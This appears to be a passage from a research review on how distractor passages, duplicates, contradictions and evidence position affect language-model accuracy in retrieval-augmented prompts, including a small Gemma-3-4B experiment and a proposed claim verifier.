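The softmax account predicts the gain on questions that kept their evidence, because fewer competitors leave more weight for the evidence. The gain also fits the readout account, since fewer passages mean less competing content for later layers to suppress. A shorter prompt could help for other reasons too.

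The gate is also poorly suited to testing the effect of near-copies, because BM25 favours passages that share words with the question. It therefore keeps many of the closest distractors and discards thousands of weaker ones, so the gain must come largely from removing weak competitors or from shortening the prompt. This agrees with the filtering experiments, where removing random passages helped about as much as removing related ones until the prompt was fairly short.

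A smaller experiment in the same paper removed passages that were closer to the question. Gemma-3-4B answered 40 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with the evidence first and the other documents chosen by a search model. Its accuracy was 55% with 30 documents, 52.5% with 20 and 55% with 10, so removing distractors didn't improve it. Cutting the documents from 30 to 10 would raise the evidence's weight from 0.30 to 0.58 if each distractor scored 2.5 below the evidence, which is roughly the evidence's margin over related passages in Llama.

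The position of the evidence affected accuracy more than the number of documents did. In prompts with 20 documents, accuracy was 52.5% with the evidence first and 32.5 to 40% in the other four positions tested. Forty questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the number of documents, but for this model, putting the passage most likely to contain the evidence first seems more useful than including fewer documents.

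### Duplicates and contradictions

Removing duplicates should help when a prompt repeats a wrong answer more often than the right one. In the earlier example, five near-copies that agreed on a wrong code gave it three times the support of the right code. If a program keeps only one of them, the wrong code's support falls to 0.61 times that of the right code. Kurfalı and Östling found that repetition sways real models.

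The same step does harm when the repeated answer is correct, because it removes duplicates that add to that answer's support. Removing passages that are merely similar is also risky. Two sentences that give different codes for the river are nearly identical in wording, and a program that keeps only one of them has no basis for choosing the correct one.

Resolving contradictory passages therefore requires deciding which one is valid, based on dates, sources or later corrections. Labelling outdated statements can be enough, as it was for GPT-4o in the dialogues of Guo and colleagues, even though the old value remained in the prompt. The label may have changed which text the model attended to or how it interpreted that text.

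Ghaffari and colleagues suggest automating this decision with a verifier, a step that lists the claims in the selected passages, the text that supports each one and any conflicts between them. The model would then answer from that list, or decline if the evidence was too weak. They have not tested the design. Much of the difficulty would move to the verifier, which would have to read the same near-copies.
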